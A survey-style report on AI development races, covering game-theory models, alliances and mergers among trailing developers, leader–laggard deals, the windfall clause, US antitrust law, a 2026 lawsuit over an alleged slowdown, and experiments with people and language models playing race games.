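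The more competitors a race has, the more likely it is that at least one will be unsafe and win. With two competitors, developers harm themselves by being unsafe when the risk is between 33% and 78%. The upper limit rises to 88% with three competitors and 94% with five, while the lower limit stays the same. Mergers therefore narrow this range, although going from three competitors to two narrows it by only 10 percentage points. Developers that follow the same strategy are equally fast in this model, so a merger can't bring a rival closer to the leader.

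If the prize is far away, profits along the way matter more. Han and colleagues found that safe behaviour usually spreads in this case, unless a setback is unlikely. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models races in which some developers have many rivals and others only a few. Unsafe behaviour is less common in these races than when all developers have the same number of rivals. Researchers have also had language models play a version of the race, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

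Imitation reasonably describes how practices spread through a large industry, but it fits a race between a few companies less well, since each can study its rivals in detail and plan its response.

### Whether racing is in a developer's own interest

Many people describe AI development as a race because companies and governments say they are racing and behave that way. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that this doesn't prove that racing is the best choice, even for a selfish developer. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do. The cities don't know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a city can't conclude that it should want a horse just because others are pulling them in.

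*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a shared danger may not deter anyone. If a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally, it has no effect on whether a developer would rather come first or second.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses payoffs like the following. Suppose AGI costs 10 to build and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each developer loses 100. The winner receives the prize only if there is no disaster, and the loser gets no prize. With a prize of 20, the winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 20 − 20 − 10 = −14, and the loser's is −20. Winning is better than losing, but both developers would be better off if nobody built AGI. Both comparisons hold for any prize between 12.5 and 37.5. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize would raise the lower limit, which is one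 argument for sharing windfalls.

The argument assumes that if one developer stops, another will soon build an equally dangerous system, so stopping doesn't prevent the disaster. If rivals would also stop, as they might in Fudenberg and Koh's models, then stopping reduces a developer's risk, and the harm from a disaster becomes a reason to stop. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, racing is the best response to a rival that races, but both firms would do better if both paced. An observer who saw both firms racing could not tell whether racing was their best option or they had failed to coordinate.

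Grace's objection applies more strongly to the leader than to a trailing developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a trailing developer that speeds up doesn't directly add to the risk until it takes the lead. In reality, a trailing developer with poor safety practices might cause a disaster itself, but its effect on the leader's behaviour could still matter more.

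### Fewer competitors or a closer rival

A merger of trailing developers reduces the number of decision-makers. In an alliance, each member can still choose to neglect safety, and sharing research may give several organisations capabilities that only one had before. The safety benefit of having fewer competitors therefore applies mainly to mergers, and is largest where any developer could win by taking risks or where all of them would have to agree to slow down.

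Alliances and mergers among trailing developers can both narrow the leader's lead. In a winner-take-all race, this probably makes a disaster more likely, because the leader has less room for precautions and more to lose by waiting. In *Racing to the Precipice*, having fewer competitors doesn't offset this added risk when everyone knows who is ahead. A close rival makes the race safer only if the leader is willing to share the market, can see what the rival is doing, and expects the rival to slow down after catching up.

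The current ranking limits the effect an alliance could have. Anthropic and OpenAI are already close, so an alliance between, say, Meta and Amazon would narrow the leader's lead only if it overtook the company in second place. Until then, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the alliance would affect the leader's precautions only if the companies were uncertain about one another's capabilities.

Partners could make good safety practices a condition of joining. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied safe developers that help each other work faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, though giving help slows the helper. They found that such help can sometimes speed up development while keeping it safe. This would let laggards catch up without neglecting safety, but a leader that saw its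 lead shrinking might still feel pressure to lower its own precautions.

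## Deals between leaders and trailing developers

A trailing developer can also negotiate with the leader, offering to stop racing in exchange for access to the leader's better technology. Such a deal is hard to enforce. No court could hold states to it, and companies that sign one may be breaking competition law.

### Older technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states trying to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery that goes beyond what either state already knows could be the breakthrough, but nobody can tell in advance which one will be. Other discoveries bring smaller benefits. A state gets the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, and half if both have it. Research can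 also cause accidents that harm both states.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader doesn't have to share anything once it reaches the breakthrough. If the laggard does research or the leader fails to share, the pact ends permanently and both go back to competing.

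If a trailing developer agrees to stop testing new technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries, the leader is certain to finish first. The trailing developer receives almost as many discoveries as it would have made itself, without paying for them. Accidents are rarer because only the leader is testing new technology.

Under a sharing deal, the leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard never falls further behind and can always return to the race with the same chance it had at the start. If the leader pays cash instead, its lead grows until the laggard is too far behind to restart, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will restart while it still can, and a leader that foresees the restart will stop paying even earlier, so the deal fails before it begins. Stafford and Trager found that sharing works and cash fails when discoveries come quickly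 but the breakthrough is probably far away. Under some other conditions, cash works and sharing does not.

A leader could also let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works, as AI companies do when they sell access to their models. A laggard that depended on such access would probably lose the ability to build its own models, so it would have the same problem as one that accepted cash.

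### Why the gap matters

A deal is easiest when the laggard is far behind and has little to give up, but only if ordinary discoveries are not too valuable. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When these discoveries are valuable enough, even a laggard with no chance at the breakthrough keeps doing research, and a leader with nothing to fear from the laggard may prefer not to share. A deal may then require a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

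In the example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. One in ten discoveries at the frontier is the breakthrough, which gives the winner 1 per period and the loser −4. Each state's research causes accidents that lower both states' payoffs by 0.25 per period on average, and a payoff loses 5% of its value for each period of delay. The table also shows the laggard's chance of winning if both states race.

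| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance in a race | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Prefers to race | Would share |
| 2 | 24% | Accepts the pact | Would share |
| 3 | 17% | Accepts the pact | Prefers not to share |

A leader that withholds one discovery keeps 0.45 per period that it would otherwise have given up, which has a present value of about 8.6. If the laggard could never catch up, the leader would lose only about 6.4 by breaking the pact, so it would break it. Of that loss, 2.7 comes from the laggard's accidents. The other 3.7 arises because the laggard makes a discovery in 40% of periods when it does its own research, but receives one in only 36% under the pact. When the laggard is close behind, a leader that breaks the pact also risks losing the race, and that added risk is enough to keep it sharing.

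Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in this example refuses to share, whatever the gap between the developers.

The pact can survive some secrecy. If the laggard can do research in secret, the leader finds out only when there is an accident or the laggard openly uses the results. The laggard may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are very damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them, such as one every ten periods. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating.

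Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union originally drafted the treaty without this access and added it after other countries objected, including several that American intelligence considered able to build a bomb within a decade. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The leaders were also not sharing technology in exchange for a guarantee of finishing first, since nuclear weapons already existed.

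The model has only two players, a limitation that matters more for AI because several developers are competing. Anthropic could share older research with Meta if Meta agreed to leave the race, but Anthropic would still have to beat OpenAI. OpenAI would gain from Meta's departure without sharing anything, so each leader would prefer that the other make the deal.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. It also changes the payoffs of the race, because the winner keeps less and the losers may value what the winner gives away.

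Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which developers trade safety for speed. Bova and colleagues measure developers' attitude to the donations on the same scale as enmity towards a rival, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. If e is the enmity between developers, d the share of the prize pledged and f the enmity towards the donations, developers choose their safety as if enmity were

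e × (1 − d)/(1 − df)

Suppose e is 1, f is 0.4, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Without the clause, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to be sure of winning, as before.

Now suppose both developers have pledged to donate half the prize. If the leader wins without a disaster, its donations are worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the trailing developer. Winning is worth 0.8 to the trailing developer, because it keeps half the prize and values the donated half at 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.48, the trailing developer's expected payoff from losing is 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144. To win, it would have to choose a safety level below 0.18, and its expected payoff would then be less than 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.144. It therefore has no reason to cut its precautions further.

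| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Trailing developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Both developers gain from the larger pledge because it removes the risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues found that the benefit of joining is greatest when the race is most dangerous, and that developers that signed before anyone was ahead would rarely want to withdraw later. But a leader that is already far ahead may prefer a smaller pledge. With a lead of 0.8, its expected payoff is 0.80 without a clause, 0.68 if it pledges 80% and 0.88 if it pledges 30%. With a lead of 1 or more, it already takes full precautions, so the clause only costs it money.

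These results depend on the developers valuing the donations. If f is 1, meaning they consider the money wasted, the clause has no effect on safety. The model also keeps each developer's capability fixed, whereas in the contest models a smaller prize leads everyone to spend less. A trailing developer that relies on outside investors might struggle to raise money after signing away most of its possible winnings.

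Developers also have a reason to leave signing to others, since they benefit from a safer race whether or not they sign. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. That would prevent free-riding, but it would also let one refusal block the whole agreement. Enforcement is harder still, because a company with AI powerful enough to earn such profits might also be able to obstruct the courts, and nobody can test its promise before it wins.

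### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, do not mention stepping aside for another project, according to Euronews (2026). In late June, the charter on OpenAI's website still included its promise to do so.

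The promise would matter more now than it did in 2018, because OpenAI has so much compute on order that its help could put another leading project too far ahead for any trailing developer to catch up. But the charter doesn't say who decides whether a project is safety-conscious or how to estimate its chance of success. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that without measurable criteria it's hard even to accuse OpenAI of changing the conditions.

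OpenAI would also be giving up its place in the race with no guarantee of getting anything in return, whereas the laggard in Stafford and Trager's pact is assured of receiving technology afterwards. A developer that cared only about avoiding a disaster might accept this, but one that also cared about its investors would have a strong reason to conclude that no rival met the conditions.

### What the leaders agreed in 2026

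In 2026, the leading developers made more progress on agreements with each other than with those behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started sharing information to detect distillation of their models, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and it can reproduce much of the existing model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation, but none of the three companies has published clear evidence of how much Chinese developers rely on it.

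The companies share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Meta and Amazon are also members, so the forum includes some trailing developers. Chinese developers are the most likely to lose. Distillation gives a laggard some of the leader's knowledge without requiring restraint in return. If the leaders manage to stop it, catching up will cost more, and a laggard might then be more interested in a negotiated exchange.

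The same three companies are planning a standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

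Stan (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards authority for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but the White House did not go ahead with a draft executive order. Nobody has yet explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

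Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI safety organization, whose effect on trailing developers depends on whom its standards cover. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models pass a capability threshold set by the organization. Some people in the industry worry that the organization will become a barrier to entry. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

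If only the leaders follow the standards and are slowed down by them, trailing developers benefit, much as an outsider benefits when its competitors merge and cut their spending. If customers or governments start to require certification from everyone, the cost of testing and audits would be hardest for small developers to bear. Open-weight developers would also find it hard to promise that nobody will remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. But certification could help a little-known developer win customers that would otherwise buy only from a leader.

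### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. Courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. Two trailing developers that pooled their research on a new model would have a good chance of qualifying. The Act doesn't protect agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a deal in which one of them stopped releasing models.

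Agreements to test each other's models or report accidents probably carry little legal risk, because they leave each company free to compete. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction of output, though Felstead considers a coordinated pause possibly the most useful safety measure available. He sees a similar problem with OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. OpenAI may decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the rival would require an agreement with it. Stafford and Trager's pact would face the same objection if two companies made it, because its main term requires one of them to stop developing AI.

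Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described arrangements the agencies were unlikely to challenge. A company can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. Felstead suggests new guidelines, or a narrow change in the law that would allow pauses linked to a demonstrated danger.

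The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. One common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares, which a merger raises by twice the product of the partners' shares. Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, an increase of more than 100 points in a concentrated market is a warning sign. If two laggards with 8% and 6% of the market merged, the increase would be 96 points. If a leader with 40% bought the smaller laggard, the increase would be 480 points. A trailing developer is therefore likely to find it easier to merge with another laggard than to sell to the leader, although the result depends on how the agencies define the market.

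Once two developers have merged, Section 1 no longer applies to agreements between them. The merged company can cancel one of its two projects, even though two separate companies might break the law by agreeing to cancel one of theirs.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

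The plaintiffs allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow their development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, but that the agreement began to form earlier. As evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

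The legal outcome will probably depend largely on whether the public statements amount to an agreement. Companies can lawfully react to what their rivals do, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing requires only that each firm expects the other to slow down too. A leader may create that expectation by announcing its plans publicly, without any contract. The plaintiffs would argue that four rivals went further by endorsing the same slowdown on the same day.

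Amodei had anticipated the problem, and he asked the government in his essay for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley has said he would never agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. The court had apparently not ruled in the case by early December.

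## Experiments on alliances and races

Economists have tested the alliance models in experiments with paid participants. In the simplest version, three players compete for a prize of 450 tokens. Each decides how many tokens to spend, with no refunds, and a spin of a wheel determines the winner. Each side's slice of the wheel is proportional to its spending, which is the contest success function with m = 1. Players gain nothing by pooling their efforts at that value. If they still want allies, or work hard for an alliance, something outside the basic theory must explain the alliance puzzle.

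### Allies who expect to fight each other

In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had two allies compete against one opponent. In one version of the game, winning allies split the prize equally, and in the other they fought each other for it in a second contest. In theory, as in the earlier example of three equal developers, allies who expect a second contest should put less effort into beating the opponent.

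The published article supports this prediction. Players who expected to fight their ally put less effort into the joint contest. After a victory, former allies also fought each other harder than strangers did.

A 2010 draft of the study reached different conclusions. In it, Ke and colleagues reported on 240 students in Munich, who played 12 rounds, changed partners and opponents between rounds, and earned about €14 each. The table compares the predictions with average spending in the last six rounds, and the measured chances of winning are calculated from that spending.

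| | Peaceful split: predicted | Peaceful split: measured | Later fight: predicted | Later fight: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies' joint spending | 50 | 148 | 18 | 134 |
| Opponent's spending | 100 | 137 | 72 | 165 |
| Allies' chance of winning | 33% | 52% | 20% | 45% |
| Each ally's spending in the later fight | none | none | 112.5 | 173 |

The difference between 148 and 134 was too small to rule out chance, and the draft concluded that the prospect of a fight did not discourage the allies. It also found no significant difference between former allies and strangers. The published findings supersede both conclusions. The draft compared former allies with only 24 strangers, all students from a single session, and behaviour varied widely between individuals, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

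Even on the draft's figures, the later fight between allies was very expensive. Each ally spent about 173 tokens on an even chance of winning 450, so reaching the fight was worth only about 52 tokens. An ally first had to spend 67 tokens on a 45% chance of beating the opponent, so it lost about 43 tokens per round overall. When allies split the prize peacefully, each gained about 43. Players who expected a fight also admitted to free-riding more often, with 48% saying they had tried to spend less than their partner, compared with about a third of those who would split the prize.

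Players spent much more than predicted in every version, which is common in contest experiments. The usual explanation is that people enjoy winning itself as well as the money. The money still mattered, since spending roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the prize to 900 tokens.

### Who wants an ally

The computer decided who was allied in that experiment, but Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) let players choose in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, a working paper published as an article in 2015. Their 231 participants, mostly students in Munich, played 30 rounds in groups of three. In half of the rounds, the computer decided whether two of the three would be allies. In the other half, those two voted, and a random draw settled disagreements. Allies who won always split the prize equally.

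In theory, each of the two should expect to earn 50 tokens with or without the alliance. The researchers therefore charged a 5-token fee for one of the options, which should have decided every vote. But only 63% of votes were for an alliance when the fee applied to competing separately, and 49% still were when it applied to the alliance.

Players who preferred to stand alone tended to try hardest. Herbst and colleagues measured effort by how much each player spent in rounds where the computer made everyone compete separately. A player who spent 100 tokens more than average in those rounds had about half the odds of voting for an alliance. This makes financial sense because allies split the prize equally but each pays for their own effort, so a player who is keen to win subsidises their partner.

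When only one of the two wanted the alliance and a random draw imposed it, the reluctant ally spent 87 tokens on average and the willing one spent 50, so the reluctant ally supplied 64% of the effort for half of the prize. Each ally spent 59 when both wanted the alliance and 52 when the computer imposed it without a vote.

Allies each spent about 10 tokens more when they had a say in forming the alliance, or about 5 more counting only alliances that both members had voted for. Herbst and colleagues suggest that choosing an alliance makes people feel more loyal to it. But the opponent also spent about 13 tokens more, so the allies won barely more often, 48% of the time instead of 47%. Their average profit fell from 46.8 tokens to 40.4.

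A trailing AI developer has more reason to offer an equal partnership if it hopes to rely on its partner than if it is confident in its own research, so such an offer may be a warning sign to the developer that receives it.

### When a lone player faces two allies

An alliance might also help its members by discouraging whoever is left out. Ke (2013) tested this in *Fight Alone or Together?*, using games that removed the usual disadvantages of an alliance. In Munich, 216 participants each played 24 rounds of one of three games and earned about €20 on average. In the first game, three players competed separately. In the second, two players were allies, and if they won, one ally received the whole prize, with a probability proportional to that ally's contribution. In the third, winning allies divided the prize in proportion to their contributions. Boudreau and Sanders analysed the same rule,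 but their model also included cost savings.

An extra token brings the same expected return in all three games. Everyone should therefore spend 100 tokens and earn 50.

| | No alliance | One ally takes the prize | Allies share by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ally's spending | 150 | 148 | 127 |
| Lone player's spending | 150 | 116 | 145 |
| Each ally's profit | −2 | 13 | 25 |
| Lone player's profit | −2 | 12 | 0 |

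(In the first column, the figures are averages for all three players.)

When one ally would take the whole prize, lone players spent about 23% less than players in the game without an alliance, and the gap was wider in the second half. When the allies shared the prize, the drop in lone players' spending was not statistically significant. This is surprising because sharing a prize is the closer form of partnership. One reason may be that allies who shared spent less than allies who didn't, so the lone player had a better chance of winning. Calculated from the averages, that chance was 36% against allies who shared and 28% against allies who didn't.

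The averages also hide that, compared with players in the game without an alliance, more of the lone players spent very little and more spent close to the maximum of 250 tokens. Ke found that women were more likely to spend little, while men tended to spend heavily at first and adjust after winning or losing. However, each alliance game had only about two dozen lone players, so the difference between men and women is based on very few people.

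The lone players had been spending too much, and by cutting back they turned a small loss into a profit of 12 tokens. A leader that cut its spending in response to an alliance of laggards might also make more money, even with a lower chance of winning.

The allies who shared the prize earned the most, although their joint chance of winning was only about 64%, slightly less than the combined 67% that two of three equal players would have if they competed separately. They earned more because they spent less, like the firms in the merger examples. Ke suggests that some free-riding remained despite the proportional rule because both allies enjoy a victory however much each contributed, so each can leave part of the work to the other.

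### Groups that choose to fight

Players in these experiments had to compete, but *Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) allowed players to refuse. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment with 368 students at Wuhan University, who earned about $10 each. In each round, a player could choose a guaranteed payment of 52 tokens or a contest with an expected profit of 50. If the two sides disagreed, a coin toss decided which choice applied.

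Some players competed alone and others in pairs. Each pair agreed on its spending in an online chat and split the cost and the prize equally, so neither member could free-ride. The researchers adjusted the prizes so that each player's expected profit from a contest was the same in every version. Anyone who cared only about money and expected others to play the equilibrium should always have taken the certain payment.

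| Situation | Share of choices in favour of the contest |
|---|---|
| One player against one | 55% |
| Two against two | 56% |
| Two against two, with the option of keeping the same partner | 63% |
| Two against one: members of the pair | 71% |
| Two against one: the single player | 42% |

Ke and colleagues predicted that pairs would be more eager to fight than individuals, even when both sides were the same size, as long as the partners could agree easily. The overall figures of 55% and 56% provide little evidence for this. The large difference appeared when a pair faced a single player. Having two members gave the pair no advantage in this contest, but the researchers found signs that players misjudged how strong each side was.

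This matters for deals with the leader, which require both sides to prefer an agreement to a race. Two laggards that have just joined forces might turn down terms that would leave them better off than competing, while an isolated developer might be more willing to settle. Unlike the students, though, two laggards that pool their compute may really be stronger, in which case their confidence would be justified.

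### Whether laggards give up

In a one-off contest, nobody is ahead when players choose their spending, so these experiments can't test the discouragement effect. Daniel Zizzo did test it in the patent-race experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2002, and found only limited support for the Harris and Vickers model.

In the more recent *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the risks that laggards take. They recruited people online to play companies in a two-player race, and 340 completed it. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round: 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance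 of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. A player who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

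The next table shows the expected points for players who never change their choice, in a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if both stay Safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move creates only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 99. Each player is therefore strongly tempted to play Unsafe once, preferably when the rival has no time left to respond.

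The researchers also used an evolutionary model like those described earlier. In its main version, players choose Unsafe about 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%. Real players were much less sensitive to the risk. They chose Unsafe just as often at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. They chose it more often at 10%, a condition the researchers added later. Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task with real money, did not predict their choices in the race.

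The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. After a player chose Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis excludes each player's first move (p = 0.113). The estimated effect reverses after a player's own Unsafe move, when players were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe if they were further ahead. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their registered hypotheses had failed.

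The game's rules could produce the same behaviour even if players had no fear of falling behind. A player who expects to lose has no reason to choose Safe, because losers are exempt from setbacks and Unsafe pays more in every round. A trailing AI developer could be harmed by its own accident, so it would have more reason to be careful than a losing player does. Players also can't quit or stop spending, so the game can't show whether those who fall behind would give up.

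Fernández Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win, or when more of the reward went to the winner. These results agree with the models in which laggards gamble.

### People and language models in the same game

In August 2026, another group that included Fernández Domingos and Han had seven language models play the same two-player race. Each model played against copies of itself, and the researchers compared its choices with those of the 340 people. *Humans Are More Diverse* gives these averages for the first five rounds, across all three risk levels.

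| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most of the models were well above or below the human average, but individual people varied widely. Some almost always chose Safe, some almost always chose Unsafe, and many mixed the two. Most of the models were far more uniform. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception to the models' uniformity, since about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

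Some of this uniformity is expected, because sixty records of one model's play are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty different people. A fairer comparison might be between each model and a single person who plays many races.

Claude Opus 5 had the simplest policy. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high, so it averaged 33%. The table of expected points shows that this policy also earns more points when both players always make the same choice. It could have done badly against a rival that didn't copy its choices.

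The researchers varied one sentence in the prompt, which described the chief of the model's company on a six-level scale from cautious to keen on risk. The share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels, depending on the model. If developers used AI agents to plan their strategy, the instructions might matter more than which model they used.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-seeking prompt, the pattern reversed, probably because players that choose Unsafe more often tend to move into the lead. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 87% of the time when last and 84% when leading.

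It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Five of the seven models were small or inexpensive versions, and none was among the strongest available by December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Stronger models may calculate better, but that alone wouldn't make them choose Safe.

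### From players to companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the study by Herbst and colleagues, the prize was worth €10, and only 6 of the 30 rounds counted towards a player's earnings. A company that overspent by half on every project would soon run out of money or investors, so the amounts students spent are a poor guide to corporate budgets. The differences between versions of the same game are more informative, because players overspent in all of them. Companies are more likely to resemble the students in holding back when they expect to fight their partners than in spending three times what theory predicts. But the founders of AI companies may want to be first for its own sake, and they have far more to spend on it than students do.

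The students in the Munich alliance experiments also made their decisions without talking to their allies, and usually had a different partner in the next round. Companies can negotiate for months, write contracts and refuse to work with a bad partner again. Ke cites experiments in which group members put in more effort when they could talk to or punish one another. Free-riding may therefore be easier to control in a real alliance, although contracts and reputation matter less if the first developer to finish takes everything and no longer needs partners. Overlapping teams ran all four alliance experiments, three of them in the same Munich laboratory, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat them.

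The greatest limitation of these experiments is that the players started in equal positions. In the alliance experiments, the lone player had no lead over its opponents because it had the same costs and spending limit as each of them, whereas a trailing AI developer would be looking for allies against a company with more compute and better models. In the AI race game, both players also started level and had the same choices throughout.

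The experiments also left out most of the conditions that make joining forces worthwhile in the models. With m = 1, combining resources brought no advantage. The allies' skills did not complement each other, their costs did not fall, and no player was too small to compete alone. The results are therefore better evidence about how partners treat each other than about whether two laggards could catch a leader. A closer test would let the weaker players decide whether to merge in the earlier example with m = 2, where two laggards do better together against a stronger leader.

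## Evidence from earlier technology contests

In several real technology contests, unlike in these experiments, competitors were already behind when they had to decide whether to join forces. The Netflix Prize, a machine-learning competition that ran from 2006 to 2009, is the closest of these to a winner-take-all race in AI. The disk-drive, chip and aircraft industries had room for several profitable companies, so they are weaker evidence about races for a single prize. But for disk drives and chips, economists have measured how much laggards innovated and what they gained by sharing research.

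### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Teams received about 100 million past ratings and had to predict nearly 3 million that Netflix withheld. Netflix squared the error of each prediction, averaged the squares and took the square root. Cinematch's error was 0.9525 stars, so a team had to reach about 0.857. More than 51,000 people from 186 countries took part, according to *Netflix awards $1M prize to improve movie picks* (2009).

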